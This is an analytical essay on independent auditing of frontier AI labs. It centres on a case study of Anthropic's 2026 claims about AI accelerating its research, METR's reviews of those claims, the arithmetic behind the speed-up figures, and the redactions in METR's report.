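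Broad access has limits too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. METR's team can still investigate a few important questions well, but readers shouldn't treat its silence on other subjects as approval.

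### Audit laws and pledges

A company that lets in assessors voluntarily can also send them away. A law could instead require audits, as Illinois' SB 315 would for developers of advanced AI. But Gujarat's factories were already legally required to have audits when their auditors were reporting most of the illegal readings as compliant. The same questions about payment, scope, access and publication apply to audits required by law, because readers may learn very little from a certificate if the company can pick the auditor, set the fee and limit the evidence.

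A public register of auditors would help with one of them. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Such a register would be most useful if it also recorded how often each auditor had rejected a company's claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body that would set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that the United States created after Enron.

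The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the one-page document in late September 2026. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

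The accord doesn't specify how the companies should carry out these reviews. ITPro reported that OpenAI cited the accord when announcing the November agreements, which may well satisfy it. The summer pilot, in which the public got a summary and the assessors couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed, might also satisfy it.

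## A full case: how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

During 2026 Anthropic made a series of claims about how much AI was helping it build better AI. It holds nearly all the evidence, and what people believe about the subject affects its share price and the rules it may have to follow. Outside assessors later examined some of that evidence, so we can compare what a reader could reasonably have believed at each point with what came out afterwards.

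### February: a survey of 16 employees

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of independent work were too easy to show Opus 4.6's limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

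According to the model's system card, however, five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been using an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Following up only on alarming answers can distort a survey even if nobody pressures the employees. Suppose eight of the 16 misread the question, and as a result four overrate the model and four underrate it. Following up only with those who overrated it would correct their mistakes and leave the other four mistakes in the results.

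In February, a reader of both documents could reasonably have thought that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't replace a researcher, since 11 of the 16 employees had called it unlikely from the start. But Anthropic's conclusion was much stronger than that, and the survey result did not show how much faster the researchers worked with AI.

### May: METR accepts the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement that included the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

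The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The first line told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the main question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result, but the mistake favoured the company, and readers could not have found it.

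METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. By May, then, an outsider had good reason to accept Anthropic's February conclusion, mostly because of evidence from outside that report.

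The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Ruling out full automation therefore did not establish how much AI was speeding up the work, which became the main question for the rest of the year.

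Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

### August: faster, but not twice as fast

By July Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in a post listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Research as a whole would speed up less. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to programming and half to waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If programming becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56, of its former time, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

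In its second risk report, released in mid-August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A speed-up of either 1.2 or 1.9 times would fit that statement.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" (quoted in the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information*). The August report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly but short of that threshold. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with noticeably less confidence because models had mastered its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026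 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

The report also included figures for an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that the index underrated Model 2 because Anthropic had built it for a specific purpose, without many general skills. If so, a reader who looked only at the index would have missed a larger improvement in the skill that mattered most here.

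In August it was therefore reasonable to believe that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, by anything from a slight amount to nearly a factor of two. The public report did not support a narrower range.

### September: Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

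A Claude model may overrate work by another Claude model, perhaps because both make the same mistakes and neither notices. Using the same rater and rules for every month would make the trend more reliable than the 26%, but only if the rater's errors did not change as the work became more complicated. Anthropic could test this by having people regrade a random sample from February and August without knowing which month each item came from.

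The 26% is also a share of work, which is hard to convert into a speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because people have to check its work.

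Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate is consistent with a sustained doubling due to AI but does not establish one. By the end of September, a reader could reasonably have raised their own estimate to around 1.5, mostly on the company's word.

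### November: what METR saw

METR examined the question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. This assessment was separate from the employee-level access for six METR staff described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, with samples of the tasks and answers. It also saw records of computing power, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and past improvements in the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods. It interviewed about 15 important staff members. Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, but withheld a few items as too sensitive and put some topics off limits in interviews.

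Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on its work. METR believed they were the two people at the company who knew most about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but Anthropic employees therefore prepared some of the evidence.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It also believed that AI caused most of the acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

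### What the 1.9 measures

The most precise figure in METR's report is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It is an estimate of how many times faster Anthropic's models gained points on the company's capabilities index after October 2025 than before.

The index, called AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, so outsiders can't recalculate the 1.9 by testing Anthropic's models on public questions.

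They also can't test all the models. The Indian Express reported that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it had added data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

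Adding unreleased models gives a fairer picture of Anthropic's current abilities, but the comparison works only if it counts such models the same way in both periods. Suppose scores always rise by 10 points a year and Anthropic always releases a model three months after finishing it. If the earlier data include only released models, dated by their release, and the later data end with an unreleased one, the last year will appear to contain 15 months of progress, and the rate will seem to have risen by 25% when it hasn't changed. METR may well have avoided this problem, and its data did include one unreleased model from 2022, but the problem is worth checking for in any comparison of this kind.

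METR gave two other reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 12 points a year, a rise to 19 is only a 1.6-fold acceleration. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because automating more research tasks may speed up progress further.

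The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in fitting trends to the scores, which is why METR's own judgement, 1.3 to 3, is wider. Quoting the interval as the range for Anthropic's actual rate of progress ignores the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

Public data give some evidence that AI progress has accelerated, but not that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a single steady trend since 2023. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. People can invent a better kind of model without much help from AI, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

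### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it used to train models. That removes one explanation but leaves others, such as better ideas from researchers. Measuring AI's share directly would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose staff couldn't use AI. METR instead estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed that the number was very uncertain.

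In informal polls, employees reported a 12-fold gain in productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. It had reason to be careful, since the programmers in its 2025 trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

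The various figures from 2026 are easier to compare when each stands next to what it measures.

| When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| By July | 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with before AI |
| August | Less than 2 times | Speed of Anthropic's research, compared with having no AI |
| September | 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude leads |
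| September | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given in the Opus 5.5 system card |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Growth of index scores, from all causes |
| November | 1.9 times | Growth of index scores from all causes, with newer unreleased models |
| November | About 12 times | Employees' estimates of their own productivity |

If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI's share of that increase, at 80%, is 0.72, which brings the old rate to about 1.7. This is one way to split the total. The 1.7 is close to the Haiku 5.5 figure by coincidence, because that figure covers all causes.

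In its August statement, Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, so the calculation is slightly different. Without AI's 0.72, the new rate of 1.9 would be 1.18, so Anthropic is progressing 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast as it would without AI. The table below shows how that result changes with the inputs.

| Total acceleration | AI's share of the increase | Speed compared with having no AI |
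|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.1 |

So Anthropic could have been right that AI had not doubled its speed, even if METR was right that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both calculations assume that the effects of AI and of other causes simply add together, and that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, although Anthropic's staff were already using it. If AI had already raised the earlier rate by 10%, the new rate would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, times the rate before AI assistance.

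That last figure affects whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own policy. "A doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" could mean that total progress has doubled since before AI assistance, or that AI alone has doubled it. The threshold is easier to meet on the first reading. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and the policy, and wrote that she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An outsider can't settle the question just by estimating the speed-up more precisely, because the answer also depends on what the policy means.

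### Why METR said the August report understated acceleration

On 5 November, METR published a second document in its *Updates*, a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redactions limited the detail METR could give in its estimates, so readers can't tell how large the understatement was.

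The statement "not yet twice as fast" may still have been true. METR's figure of 1.9 includes models that Anthropic finished after the August report, and it measures total acceleration. But a report can understate a speed-up without containing a false sentence, for example by leaving out the measurements that showed it most clearly. Comparing the public version with the private one revealed something that even a careful reading of the public wording could not have.

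If Anthropic had wanted its August report to impress investors, it would have had more reason to exaggerate the acceleration than to understate it. Understatement would better fit other motives, such as reassuring regulators or postponing the extra duties that come with losing confidence in a model's limits. In February the company said these would include writing more comprehensive risk reports. It could also have left out details to protect trade secrets. METR's finding doesn't show which motive applied, but it is evidence against the idea that Anthropic always exaggerates the speed of AI.

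### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information in it. METR could tell readers what kinds of access it had, whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether its findings depended on what was missing. It used that right to say that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

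The public version therefore relies more on the index than METR's reasoning did. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, readers would have needed expert help, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. The public has heard from only one assessor, and with evidence this ambiguous, another competent assessor could reach a different conclusion from the same files.

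There are reasons to give METR's judgement considerable weight. It takes no payment for such work. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Wishful thinking is less likely to lead people to a result they didn't expect. But METR isn't entirely disinterested. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million, partly to track recursive self-improvement, and its supporters may value that work more if the danger looks close.

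Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, many of which matched his own. He cited commercial sensitivity and argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought the company had made the right call, though it was still weighing the arguments.

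His reason is a good one for hiding a new training method. It is less convincing for hiding an overall estimate of the speed-up, since a rival who learns that the figure is 1.6 rather than 1.4 learns little about how to go faster. For some of the removed figures, the strength of his reason may be somewhere between these two cases. Competitors who saw a graph showing that one part of training had become much more efficient, for instance, could learn where to look for improvements even without a description of the method.

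Anthropic could answer part of this objection by showing the full report to someone else who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena it. A second group of assessors could also read the evidence before seeing METR's conclusions. If they reached a similar figure, readers would no longer depend on one organisation's interpretation.

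METR's view of the next 12 months warrants extra caution. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in that time. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR said it was not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't see what might change METR's mind again.

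### How far to believe it, and what to look for next

By November a reader could be fairly confident that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on the tasks in its index. It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. Suppose that at the end of September a reader thought there was a 70% chance that AI was making Anthropic's progress at least 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of reaching its published conclusions if this was true, and a 20% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and METR's conclusions raise the reader's probability to about 88%.

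Someone who worries that Anthropic's choice of evidence could have misled METR might replace the 20% with 40%. Belief then rises only to about 78%. All these inputs are guesses, but the claim comes out probable with either figure. The stronger claim that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's speed requires most of the estimates to be near the top of their ranges.

McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. The most useful thing the analysis could include is a separate figure for how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, with the method behind it. Anthropic should also state which period it uses as the baseline, whether it counts unreleased models in both periods, and which reading of "doubling" it applies. If it gives a figure below 2 without those details, readers won't be able to tell whether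 the figure fits METR's findings or contradicts them.
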